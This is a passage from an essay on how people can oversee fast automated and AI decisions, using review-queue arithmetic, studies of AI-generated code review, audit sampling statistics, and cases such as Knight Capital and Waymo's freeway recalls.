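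The program averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved or blocked them one at a time. But people had time to stop the whole program, with 89 minutes of warnings before the market opened and then 45 minutes of visible trouble. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure that told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits the firm was supposed to stay within.

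One of those limits would probably have prevented most of the loss. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the program that sent the orders. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2 million every second. An automatic stop could have acted almost immediately, while even a very alert person who stopped the program after one minute would have let through about $150 million.

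People have to exercise this kind of control in advance, as with the surgical tracker's settings. At Knight, a second technician could have noticed the missing code in an unhurried check in the days before 1 August.

### A queue of eighty reviews a day

The AI-generated brackets that an engineer has to approve, by contrast, can wait, so the relevant measure is review capacity, the number of decisions that the available people can examine properly in a given time. For example, five engineers who each did 16 half-hour reviews in an eight-hour day would review 80 designs.

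It may seem that they can comfortably accept anything up to 80. But designs don't arrive evenly and some reviews take longer than others, so a queue forms well before that point. The simplest formula for a queue gives the average time between a design's arrival and the end of its review:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 60 designs arriving a day, a design takes on average 1/20 of a working day, or 24 minutes, to get through review. With 76, it takes 1/4 of a day, or two hours, so increasing arrivals by about a quarter makes the time five times as long. With 79, it takes a full working day.

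The 24-minute figure is too low, because the review alone takes 30 minutes. The formula treats the team as one reviewer who finishes a design every six minutes. The standard version for five separate reviewers gives about 41 minutes at 60 arrivals and two and a quarter hours at 76. The simple formula therefore underestimates the delay when the team is fairly quiet, but it correctly shows how steeply the delay grows as the team nears capacity.

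Both versions also assume that designs arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. They assume too that reviewers take designs in order and that the process has run long enough to settle down. AI tools break some of these assumptions. Software that produces 200 brackets at once gives the team two and a half days of work, even if the rest of the month is quiet. The wait would be shorter if all reviews took the same time, which is one reason to keep designs small and similar.

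Rejected designs also add to the queue. If reviewers send back one design in five every time, and each comes back for another review, 60 new designs a day become 75 reviews a day. The average time per review then rises from 24 minutes to 96. A tool that produces more designs of lower quality therefore adds both new designs and repeat reviews to the queue.

At 100 arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a stable length. If every review still takes half an hour, the backlog grows by 20 designs a day, and after four working weeks the newest design has five days of work ahead of it. The engineers could instead divide their 2,400 minutes among 100 designs and spend 24 minutes on each, but that leaves no spare time for a busy morning. To keep the average time to two hours, they would have to review 104 designs a day, at about 23 minutes each.

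A cut in review time from 30 minutes to 23 seems harmless, and it can happen without a manager announcing it. If arrivals double again, the same reasoning gives less than 12 minutes. The engineer who had forty pages to approve in one afternoon had about six minutes for each.

### What happened at software firms

Software companies provide the best field evidence because their tools record when someone writes code, who reviews it and when it reaches users. A programmer or an AI agent submits code as a pull request, a batch of changes that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program.

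*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the figures from the paper's November update. The data now cover 445 million actions, such as code submissions and meetings, by 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

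Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of AI by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. Suppose that code output grew by 40% at firms that had just adopted AI agents, and by 10% over the same months at firms that had not. They would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the agents. This is valid only if output would have grown at similar rates in both groups without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth. The estimates would be wrong if firms tended to buy agents just as they began an ambitious project.

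| After a firm adopts AI agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Reviewers' comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |

A task counts as finished when its code is running in the live product, so more than half of the increase in pull requests had disappeared by the time the software reached users. Woodruff had claimed days earlier that most teams respond to a large increase in code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The firms had put an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

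If review labour grew by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, labour per pull request grew by only about 6%, and labour per line of code hardly changed. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are now reading harder, but these figures point to a more modest change. Dividing averages gives only a rough estimate, which also depends on how the paper measures labour. Still, it suggests that reviewers kept roughly their old standard and that much of the extra time is spent waiting, as the queue formula would predict for a team close to its capacity.

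Woodruff also attributes the gap between pull requests and finished tasks to reviewers who catch bad code and send it back. That probably explains some of the gap, but programmers with agents may also split the same task into more pull requests or write code that nobody ends up using.

The estimate has changed between versions of the paper. The August version, which used data from 718 firms up to March 2026, found that agents had no significant effect on finished work, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The November estimate is above 12%. Better agents, better-organised firms or the change in the sample could each explain the difference, so the claim that agents produce more code but no more software is already doubtful.

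The paper's evidence on safety is also limited. Woodruff points out that firms that pay to track their engineers may be more disciplined than most. The paper counts bug reports but has no data on outages, and a single serious outage can matter more than hundreds of small bugs. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code.

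In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found an even larger gap in different data. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. By their estimates, as summarised in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), saved code changes rose by 180% with autonomous agents, but software releases rose by only 30%. They also estimate that AI and human effort are strong complements, so more AI is a poor substitute for missing human work. Customer demand may be a constraint as well as review, and faster review would not increase it. In four large app stores, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

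The results for quality look worse in data from a vendor. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures that the analytics company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. These teams may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's.

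Engineers' accounts help explain the delays. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey that LeadDev, which runs publications and conferences for software engineering leaders, published that November. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% work at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an obvious interest in review being seen as a bottleneck.

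Some of the answers are less favourable to the sponsor. At 82% of respondents' organisations, developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, so agents' reviews usually supplement human review. But that human review is often partial: 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that spending the same effort on each line does not guarantee that reviewers understand it.

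### Aircraft, plants and medical devices

Software firms can usually undo a bad change in minutes and send every user a correction. A manufacturer that finds a weak bracket in 300 aircraft has to ground or inspect them. Missed errors therefore cost the manufacturer more, so it might need far more review than the level that keeps bug reports steady at a software firm.

Programmers also have automated tests that run in minutes. For a physical part, somebody may have to build a sample, shake it on a test rig and inspect it for cracks. The rig can test only so many samples at a time, and adding reviewers won't change that. For medical devices and aircraft, a regulator may also have to accept a change, which the firm can't speed up by moving its programmers to review. If AI drafts designs as fast in these industries as it writes code, the bottleneck could be tighter than the one Chen and Stratton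 measured.

But these industries make fewer changes, and they expect checking to take much of the schedule. An aircraft programme with one design review a month works differently from a software team with a steady stream of pull requests, so the percentages from software are a poor guide to how long the programme's review queue would be. The principle that carries over best is that work piles up in front of the slowest step, whether that is a reviewer, a test rig or a regulator.

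The comparison with Knight is weaker for operating decisions, because Knight could stop further losses by disconnecting from the market. The operators of a chemical plant may need hours to shut it down safely, and nobody can switch off an aircraft's controls in mid-flight.

### Six ways to respond

The table returns to the team of five engineers who face 100 designs a day. The shares in it are illustrations.

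| Response | What it looks like | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Seven engineers can handle 112 designs | Pay, and the time newcomers need to learn the designs |
| Shallower review | Five engineers spend about 23 minutes on each design | More missed faults, in unknown numbers |
| Review by risk | 70 designs get a full review and 30 go ahead after automatic tests | Faults in designs that somebody wrongly classed as low-risk |
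| Machine reviewers | AI checks all 100 and sends the doubtful ones to people | Faults that the designing and reviewing AI both miss, and false alarms |
| A limit on the machine's pace | The software may submit 70 designs a day | Good designs arrive later or not at all |
| Approving rules | Engineers approve a rule that covers 70 designs and review the other 30 | A mistake in the rule affects every design it covers |

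Hiring more reviewers maintains the standard of review and is the easiest response to defend to a customer. But reviewers differ in how well they know the work. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A new engineer can read a bracket's dimensions without knowing that a similar bracket cracked in 2019. Firms may also be cutting back on hiring. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its models, people described few layoffs but less hiring.

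Review becomes shallower by default, because this needs no budget and no decision. It could even be right, if the last seven minutes of each review find almost nothing. A firm can't know this unless it counts the faults that get through, and in the LeadDev survey only 22% of respondents said that their organisations track defects that reach users. Woodruff warns that when review gets faster because of smaller changes and better tests, it looks the same on a manager's screen as when people approve things without reading them.

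Reviewing changes by risk lets engineers spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) similarly contrasts a lone developer who has no users yet with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access permissions or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that part of the system, whether a person or an AI wrote them. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes reach users without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for human review, people review all of that engineer's changes until their record improves.

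The weak point is sorting the designs that need a full review from those that don't. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look. Sorting also takes time. If an engineer spends two minutes classing each of the 100 designs, the team can do about 73 full reviews a day instead of 80. With 70 designs to review, the average time to get a design through review rises from 48 minutes to more than two hours. An AI could do the sorting instead, but it would then be deciding which of its own designs a person sees.

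Machine review is the only response that can grow as fast as the machine's output. Suppose that ten of the 100 designs are faulty, and that a reviewing AI catches eight of them but wrongly flags 18 sound ones. The engineers then have 26 designs to examine, which takes 13 of their 40 hours, and two faulty designs go ahead. Whether two is acceptable depends on how many the alternative would miss. If five hurried engineers would catch only six of the ten, the AI is the better reviewer.

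These numbers hold only if the reviewing AI's mistakes are largely separate from the designing AI's. A model that uses a wrong load case when it designs a bracket will probably use it again when it checks the bracket. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, would not rely on the agent that generated the code for the code's final validation. Using a different model for the review helps, though both models may have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. A different kind of check, such as a simulation or a physical test, is more independent than a review by a similar AI.

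So far, AI reviewers have not removed the bottleneck. By the November update, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still wrote most of the reviews and approval still took longer. The tools may have prevented even longer delays, and they will presumably improve. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article on their study. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, so a tool that raises more flags currently creates more work for people.

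Limiting the machine's pace wastes little, because its time costs much less than an engineer's. If the software may submit only 70 brackets a day, it can spend the rest of its time simulating designs more thoroughly and discarding the weak ones, so fewer would come back for a second review. Woodruff similarly advises programmers to generate half as much and keep each change small. The limit also has drawbacks, because the software now chooses which 70 designs the engineers see, and a competitor without a limit may release its product sooner.

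The competitor's advantage could be large. Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. According to Woodruff, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Numbers like these will tempt managers to cut review, even though a five-year simulation is not a forecast in a field that changes every few months. A limit on output will therefore not last long if the firm's sales department can lift it in a busy quarter.

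When engineers approve a rule, they stop reviewing the many designs it covers, and the machine replaces them in those decisions. They might let any bracket go ahead if it uses an approved alloy, exceeds its required strength by 50% and does not carry a safety-critical part. They could spend a week on that rule and still save time within a month. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes a similar approach for software, in which written specifications constrain what the AI generates.

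Knight's loss shows the danger of a mistake in a rule. Such a mistake makes every bracket under the rule wrong in the same way, with nobody checking them individually, whereas a reviewer who misjudges a bracket gets only that one wrong. Engineers who approve rules should therefore also limit how many decisions the machine may make before someone looks at the results, and examine a sample afterwards.

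These responses work best in combination. A firm that doesn't yet know how many faults its reviewers miss should probably limit the machine first, because that is the easiest choice to reverse if it turns out to be wrong. It can then measure what full review catches and use the result to decide which designs could safely be left to a rule or a machine reviewer. Shallower review is the only one of the six responses that I would expect a firm to adopt without noticing, and a firm should adopt it only deliberately.

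### When waiting helps and when it harms

A deliberate delay can be worthwhile even if the reviewers are not busy. It gives people time to find missing information, ask a colleague or cancel an order before the factory cuts metal. It also limits how much damage a faulty machine can do before someone notices. A delay makes the most sense when a decision is expensive to reverse and waiting a day does little harm, such as when ordering the tools to make a new part.

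A delay helps only if someone uses it to review the decision. Knight's staff received 97 emails in the 89 minutes before the market opened, but reading them was no one's job. If a firm has its software wait until Friday to order a bracket, a named person needs to check the order before then.

Waiting also does harm that is easy to overlook. A reviewer who approves a faulty part has signed a form, but nobody has signed anything when a better part sits in the queue for three weeks while the old one keeps failing. Reviewers who are held responsible only for the faults they approve will tend to be too slow.

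As a rough calculation, suppose that 2% of designs are faulty, a review catches half of these, and each fault that gets through costs $50,000. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $500. Suppose also that the half hour an engineer spends on each review costs $50, and that a day's delay costs $1,000 per design. When 60 designs arrive a day, the average delay is 1/20 of a day and costs $50, so each review costs $100 in total. At 76 designs a day, the delay costs $250 and the total is $300, so the review is still worth it. At 79, the average delay is a whole day, and each review costs $1,050 to prevent a loss of $500.

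The review is as good as before, but because of the queue, the delay now outweighs its benefits. A fuller calculation would also subtract the value lost when reviewers wrongly reject good designs. However, averages are a poor guide where a single fault could kill people. A firm could not reasonably skip the review of an aircraft's wing mounting because the queue was long that week.

Some decisions cannot wait for human review at all, because the delay would cause the harm that the review is supposed to prevent. An alert that a clamp is missing has to reach the surgeon before the patient is closed up, and a car's emergency brake has to engage before anyone could approve it.

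Designers can often let a machine take a protective action on its own but require a person to reverse it. A machine may close a valve, sound an alert or stop trading immediately, while only a person may reopen the valve or resume trading. The machine can then respond quickly when delay is dangerous, and people have time to check that it is safe to restart. But a plant that shuts down every week for no reason loses money, and its operators will eventually look for a way to disable the automatic shutdown.

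This arrangement works only if there is a safe state to move to. An aircraft on its final approach cannot safely just stop, and continuing, climbing away and handing control to the pilot all carry risks. Engineers then have to decide in advance what the machine should do in each situation, and test its responses in simulation at full speed, because the pilot may have only seconds to disagree.

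## Auditing machine decisions after they are made

In a post-hoc audit, people examine all or a sample of a machine's decisions after they take effect. People can do this even when the machine has to decide in milliseconds. The table compares post-hoc audits with other kinds of review for software that orders brackets.

| Kind of review | When it happens | What people examine | What they can still change |
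|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the order goes out | Each bracket | That order |
| Live monitoring | While the software runs | Totals and alarms, such as a sudden rise in orders | Whether the software keeps running |
| Post-hoc audit | Hours, days or weeks later | Records of some or all orders, including ones that seem fine | Later orders, and earlier ones that the firm can still recall |
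| Accident investigation | After a bracket breaks | One failure and what led to it | Later designs and rules |

Unlike an accident investigation, which starts from a failure, an audit also covers decisions that nobody has complained about, so it can find a weak bracket before it breaks.

The line between auditing and live monitoring is less clear. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the relationship between the two as an open question. The report, written for NIST, the US standards institute, draws on three workshops and 87 papers about AI systems in use. In practice, auditing and monitoring help people notice different things about the bracket software. Someone watching a screen can see that orders have tripled since lunch, but it may take an hour with the full record to see that the software used the wrong loads for one bracket.

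### The argument for letting the machine act first

Systems engineers already support much of what an audit needs. SERC's summary of its 2025 workshop treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life. It also recommends that alerts, fallbacks and ways of disabling a model leave an auditable trail. But it calls for human checkpoints too, so it supports auditing alongside approval rather than in place of it.

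In *AI auditing AI*, Shark, a policy scholar at George Mason University, comes closer to arguing for a replacement. Shark thinks AI systems are too complex and fast for people to oversee alone, and proposes that other AI systems do the large-scale checking while people set the standards and make the final judgement.

The full argument for auditing decisions instead of approving them has to be reconstructed from pieces like these. It has four premises:

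- People cannot review the decisions beforehand, or could do so only in name.
- People can find the errors afterwards.
- The harm done in the meantime is tolerable or reversible.
- What the audit finds changes later decisions.

The premise that people cannot review decisions beforehand is plainly true of a car's emergency brake. It is also true in practice of software that makes 10,000 decisions a day, since five engineers working eight hours would have about 14 seconds for each. But firms often choose that speed. If a firm could slow the software down without losing much, prior review is inconvenient but possible, and the premise does not hold.

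Errors are sometimes easier to find after a decision is made, because new evidence appears that no reviewer could have had, such as a bracket cracking or a customer returning it. However, Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. A choice between a lighter bracket and a stiffer one may never have a correct answer, and auditors can then only ask whether the choice followed the priorities the firm had set.

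Auditing after the fact can be adequate for some of a machine's decisions and not for others, because how much harm is tolerable depends on the decision. A firm that finds it has ordered the wrong washers can cancel the order, but an audit that follows an injury comes too late to undo it.

It is easy to overlook whether an audit's findings will change later decisions. A participant in a NIST workshop complained that it was unclear what the plan was after somebody detected an anomaly. Without such a plan, a warning does little good, as happened at Knight Capital, where 97 emails went unread. A firm that uses another company's model may also be unable to correct the model, and can then only restrict what it uses it for.

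### What to record and which decisions to examine

To audit an order for a bracket, an engineer needs to know what information the software had. The record should include the loads it assumed, the options it discarded, the tests it ran, the model version, and the rule that let the order go ahead. It should also have space to add what happened next. The firm must store the decision itself. AI models can give different answers to the same input, so running the software again may not reproduce the error.

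Records of machine decisions can be hard to keep. Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered across many computers and hard to combine, and that they may contain private information. Giving every decision its own number, which each program copies into its log, makes the logs easier to combine.

Auditors then have to choose which decisions to examine. Suppose that 0.1% of the 10,000 daily decisions are faulty, which makes ten a day. If the auditors pick n decisions at random and recognise every fault in them, their chance of catching at least one is:

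1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the error rate, so 1 − p is the chance that one decision is sound, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are.

| Decisions examined | Chance of catching at least one error if 0.1% are faulty | Upper bound on the error rate if auditors find none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that if n randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, an error-free sample of this size would occur less than 5% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 100 decisions can rule out an error rate above about 3%, but a 3% rate would still mean 300 faulty decisions a day.

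These figures hold only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, they must review 6,000 decisions instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching a fault, and the upper bound on the fault rate after a clean sample doubles to about 6/n.

Managers often describe an audit by the percentage of decisions it covers. Matthew Arthurs, who has run engineering and operations programmes in regulated industries, criticises this habit in *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership. In one example, an insurer's AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If the team can examine 100 a week, its coverage falls from 10% to 2%.

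A team that checks 100 random decisions a week can estimate the error rate about as well after the weekly total rises from 1,000 to 5,000, but it misses many more individual errors. If 1% of decisions are faulty, the team still catches about one fault a week, but misses about 49 instead of nine.

Auditors can catch more faults by looking where they are likely. Suppose 500 of each day's brackets only just meet their strength requirement, and 1% of these are faulty. A sample of 100 from this group has a 63% chance of containing a fault, compared with 10% for a sample of 100 from all the brackets. But auditors who check only this group learn nothing about the other 9,500 brackets, and the firm may be wrong about where the risk lies. A sensible audit takes part of its sample from the risky group and the rest at random.

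Any recorded cases in which an engineer overrode the machine are also worth examining, because one of the two was probably wrong. They cannot replace a random sample, since they include only the problems that somebody noticed at the time. Arthurs adds that certain events should automatically increase scrutiny, including a new model version, a change in the data, a rise in complaints, and new uses of the system.

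### How many faulty decisions take effect first

An audit always leaves a gap in which faulty decisions take effect. A simple formula gives its size:

faulty decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days of delay

A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes 70 errors during a seven-day delay (10,000 × 0.001 × 7). If each error costs $50 to put right, the firm loses $3,500. At $50,000 each, the figure used earlier for a missed bracket fault, it loses $3.5 million.

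Even this is optimistic, because it assumes auditors find the problem on their first attempt. If they examine 700 of each week's 70,000 decisions, they have only about an even chance of catching any fault. On average, about 140 faulty decisions would take effect before they found one.

Auditing daily instead of weekly cuts the 70 to 10, even if the machine does not improve. A firm with a fixed number of auditors might therefore do better to have them examine 100 decisions every evening than 700 every Friday. The total work is the same, but the auditors find a serious fault sooner.

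### Who audits, and what makes them stop the machine

The auditors should understand brackets, and they should not have built the software or stand to lose a bonus if the firm stops using it. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants mostly agreed on the need for monitoring but had not settled who should do it. One asked how anyone could trust companies to check their own compliance. An outside auditor is more independent but knows less about the firm's products, so a firm might have its own engineers check the routine sample and bring in outsiders to re-examine some of it. AI can screen the rest of the records, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the AI under audit.

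The firm also has to decide in advance which audit findings will lead it to stop the machine. Suppose auditors examine 100 random decisions at the end of each day, and a bad software update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%.

| Rule | False alarms before the update | Average time to stop after the update | Faulty decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the day's sample contains one error | About every 10 days | 1.6 days | About 160 |
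| Stop if it contains two errors | About every seven months | 3.8 days | About 380 |

The stricter rule prevents about 220 faulty decisions after a bad update, but it also stops a machine that is working properly about three times a month. A compromise is to examine several hundred more decisions that night after one error, and to stop the machine after two. These rules suit ordinary faults. If a fault could kill someone, engineers should stop the machine after a single case and keep it stopped until they understand the fault.

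After a stop, engineers need to correct the bracket, find out why the software chose it, search the records for other brackets with the same cause, and recall those they can. They then change the rule, the data or the model, and run the new version on the stored cases to check that it corrects the errors without introducing new ones. The machine can resume with a lower limit on its daily orders until a new sample supports a higher one.

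### Evidence before the machine gets the decision

A firm can use the same statistics before it gives the machine any authority. Danny O'Leary and Allison Ledford set out rules for doing this in the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's *INSIGHT*. Their software, described earlier, recommends whether to treat two differently named pieces of data as having the same meaning. They advise an organisation to begin with a pilot in "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations but the organisation still decides through its existing review process.

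The organisation also builds a test set of 200 to 500 cases its analysts have already labelled. At least 80%, and preferably 90%, of the software's recommendations to merge two pieces of data should be right. The organisation counts a target as met only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it.

Under this last rule, getting 90 out of 100 right doesn't establish 90% accuracy, because the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The result clears the 80% minimum, but software that is right only 85% of the time could easily score 90 in a sample of 100. To establish 90%, the software would need at least 96 out of 100, 189 out of 200, or 464 out of 500. A larger test can show that software beats the target even when its true accuracy is only slightly higher.

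The target covers only recommendations to merge, so if 200 labelled cases produce 60 such recommendations, at least 59 of those 60 must be right. Software could reach a high score by recommending only the obvious merges, so O'Leary and Ledford track how many cases it leaves undecided. They would rely on its stated confidence only if that confidence differs from its actual accuracy by less than ten percentage points on average.

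Their early results show why they insist on this. In one synthetic test, the software at first failed to match any of 12 pairs in which the same item appeared in two kinds of source, such as an email and a database. After they added an explicit rule that such differences do not make two items distinct, it matched 10. The finding clearly changed later decisions, but the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 12 runs from 55% to 95%, so the test doesn't establish a success rate of even 80%.

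O'Leary and Ledford propose these rules for software that advises analysts, and want the analysts to keep the authority to decide. A firm that planned to let the software merge data by itself would need at least as much evidence. It would also have to keep auditing afterwards, because the labelled cases come from the past and the company's data will change.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Some machines already in use, such as Waymo's cars, make decisions that nobody can approve one by one. A car steers and brakes continuously, and remote staff can help when it has a problem but cannot review each movement. People learn how good the decisions were mainly by studying them afterwards.

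Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Only a large record of past decisions can provide this kind of evidence.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Evidence about a new version builds up slowly. If it drives three million miles without a serious crash, the 3/n rule excludes a serious-crash rate above about one per million miles, but the new version's rate could still be higher than the old one's.

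*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which the company's cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April. According to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

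Similar incidents in May led Waymo to pause freeway rides nationwide. On 16 June, it began updating the software so that the cars would detect and avoid closed construction zones (recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Its recall covers all 4,488 vehicles and keeps them off freeways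 until engineers find a lasting remedy.

This history supports some premises of the argument for auditing much better than others. Prior approval was impossible, and people found errors afterwards and stopped the machine twice. But the correction between the two stops did not work well enough. A correction for school buses also fell short. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring caught the event, and the company updated the software. Yet most of the violations regulators are now examining happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

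So Waymo could withdraw a permission faster than it could repair the underlying fault. The company took the same approach to floods. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), some cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While engineers worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather conditions under which the cars could drive and updated their maps. An organisation that audits its machines should likewise be able to withdraw only some of their permissions, because it will hesitate to act if it can only leave everything running or stop everything.

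Whether the harm was tolerable is harder to judge. Claims Journal reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Even with no collisions in the 11 incidents from October and November, the chance of a collision in each incident could be as high as about 24%. The DMV acted before any collision because workers and equipment were present in the zones the cars kept entering.

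A routine random sample would almost certainly have missed the problem. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in about 40 days come to roughly one in 260,000 rides. An auditor who examined 1,000 random rides would have had about a 0.4% chance of finding one. Sampling only freeway rides would improve the odds, but someone would first have to suspect freeways. For faults this rare, reports from police, road workers and the cars' own monitoring are far more useful than random checks.

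The case also shows the value of letting someone outside the company halt the service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader data reporting and more ways to enforce the rules. Companies have commercial reasons to restore a service quickly, but a regulator can demand evidence first. The crash statistics still favour Waymo, whose city rides may prevent injuries that human drivers would have caused. They are a reason to keep the cars running on streets where they have a good record, but not to overlook a known fault on freeways.

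### Releasing a flawed bridge design

A bridge is a much harder case for the argument. Suppose AI software designs a road bridge and releases the design to the builders without prior approval. One connection is too weak and will fail after some years of heavy traffic.

Building a bridge takes months or years, so a thorough three-week check of the design beforehand would delay it only slightly. The premise that prior review is impossible or meaningless is therefore false here, even if software produced the design in an hour.

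The harm an error does depends on when the audit happens. If an engineer finds a weak connection in a bridge design before anyone cuts the steel, the correction requires a new drawing. If the engineer finds it halfway through construction, builders have to tear out finished work. Once the bridge is open, the engineer may find it too late to protect the people on it. An audit before construction would protect them only if it covered every bridge and builders had to wait for it to finish, which would make it prior approval of construction.

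Sampling doesn't help much either. If a firm releases ten bridge designs a year and an audit of all ten finds nothing, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. Even at a true rate of 1%, the firm would release a flawed bridge about once every ten years, and improving later designs after an audit would not make up for that. The firm should have engineers review every bridge before construction, which it can easily afford for ten designs a year.

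Auditing is still useful within the project. The software may make thousands of small choices about bolts, plates and the spacing of reinforcement, far more than anyone could approve individually. Engineers can let it make them, then audit a sample and check how the whole structure bears its loads before releasing the design, while the choices exist only in the drawings.

Records also remain useful after a bridge opens. If engineers discover that the software underestimated one kind of load, they can search the records for every earlier design that relied on it and inspect those bridges first, which prior approval alone would not let them do.

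An audit can correct a decision only if it finishes while the decision can still be undone. If software releases a bracket design at noon and places the order at midnight, an afternoon audit can still catch a mistake in time. If the software places the order immediately, the audit can help only with later brackets, unless the supplier accepts cancellations.

### Objections and how well auditors can answer them

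The most obvious objection is that an audit a week later does nothing for people whom a faulty decision has already injured. One reply is to have a new version make only 1% of the 10,000 daily decisions for its first week. An error rate of 0.1% would then produce on average less than one faulty decision that week, instead of 70. But the firm also learns less, because even if auditors examine all 700 decisions and find no errors, the error rate could still be about 0.4%.

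When a single fault could kill someone and there is time for a review, starting small isn't enough, and people should approve the decision beforehand. Where waiting is dangerous, as with emergency braking, the fair comparison is between how often the machine makes the mistake and how often a person in the same position would.

Another objection is that samples miss rare errors, as they almost certainly would have at Waymo. Automatic checks can search every decision for known faults, such as a bracket with a missing load case, and engineers can simulate rare situations. But a new kind of fault that triggers no alarm or complaint may stay hidden for years. Participants in NIST's workshops raised a related worry, the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data is plentiful rather than where the problem is likely to be. No sampling plan removes that risk entirely, which is a reason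 to limit how much harm any single decision can do.

Hindsight can also bias an audit, because an auditor who knows that a bracket cracked will probably find its design careless, even if it was the best choice given the information the software had. The firm may then reject good decisions and copy poor ones because of how they happened to turn out. One remedy is to mix failed brackets with sound ones and hide the outcomes until the auditor has judged each decision from the record. The auditor can then see the outcome and consider whether the software should have had better information. Someone still has to learn from the outcome, since it may be the only evidence that everyone had misunderstood the loads.

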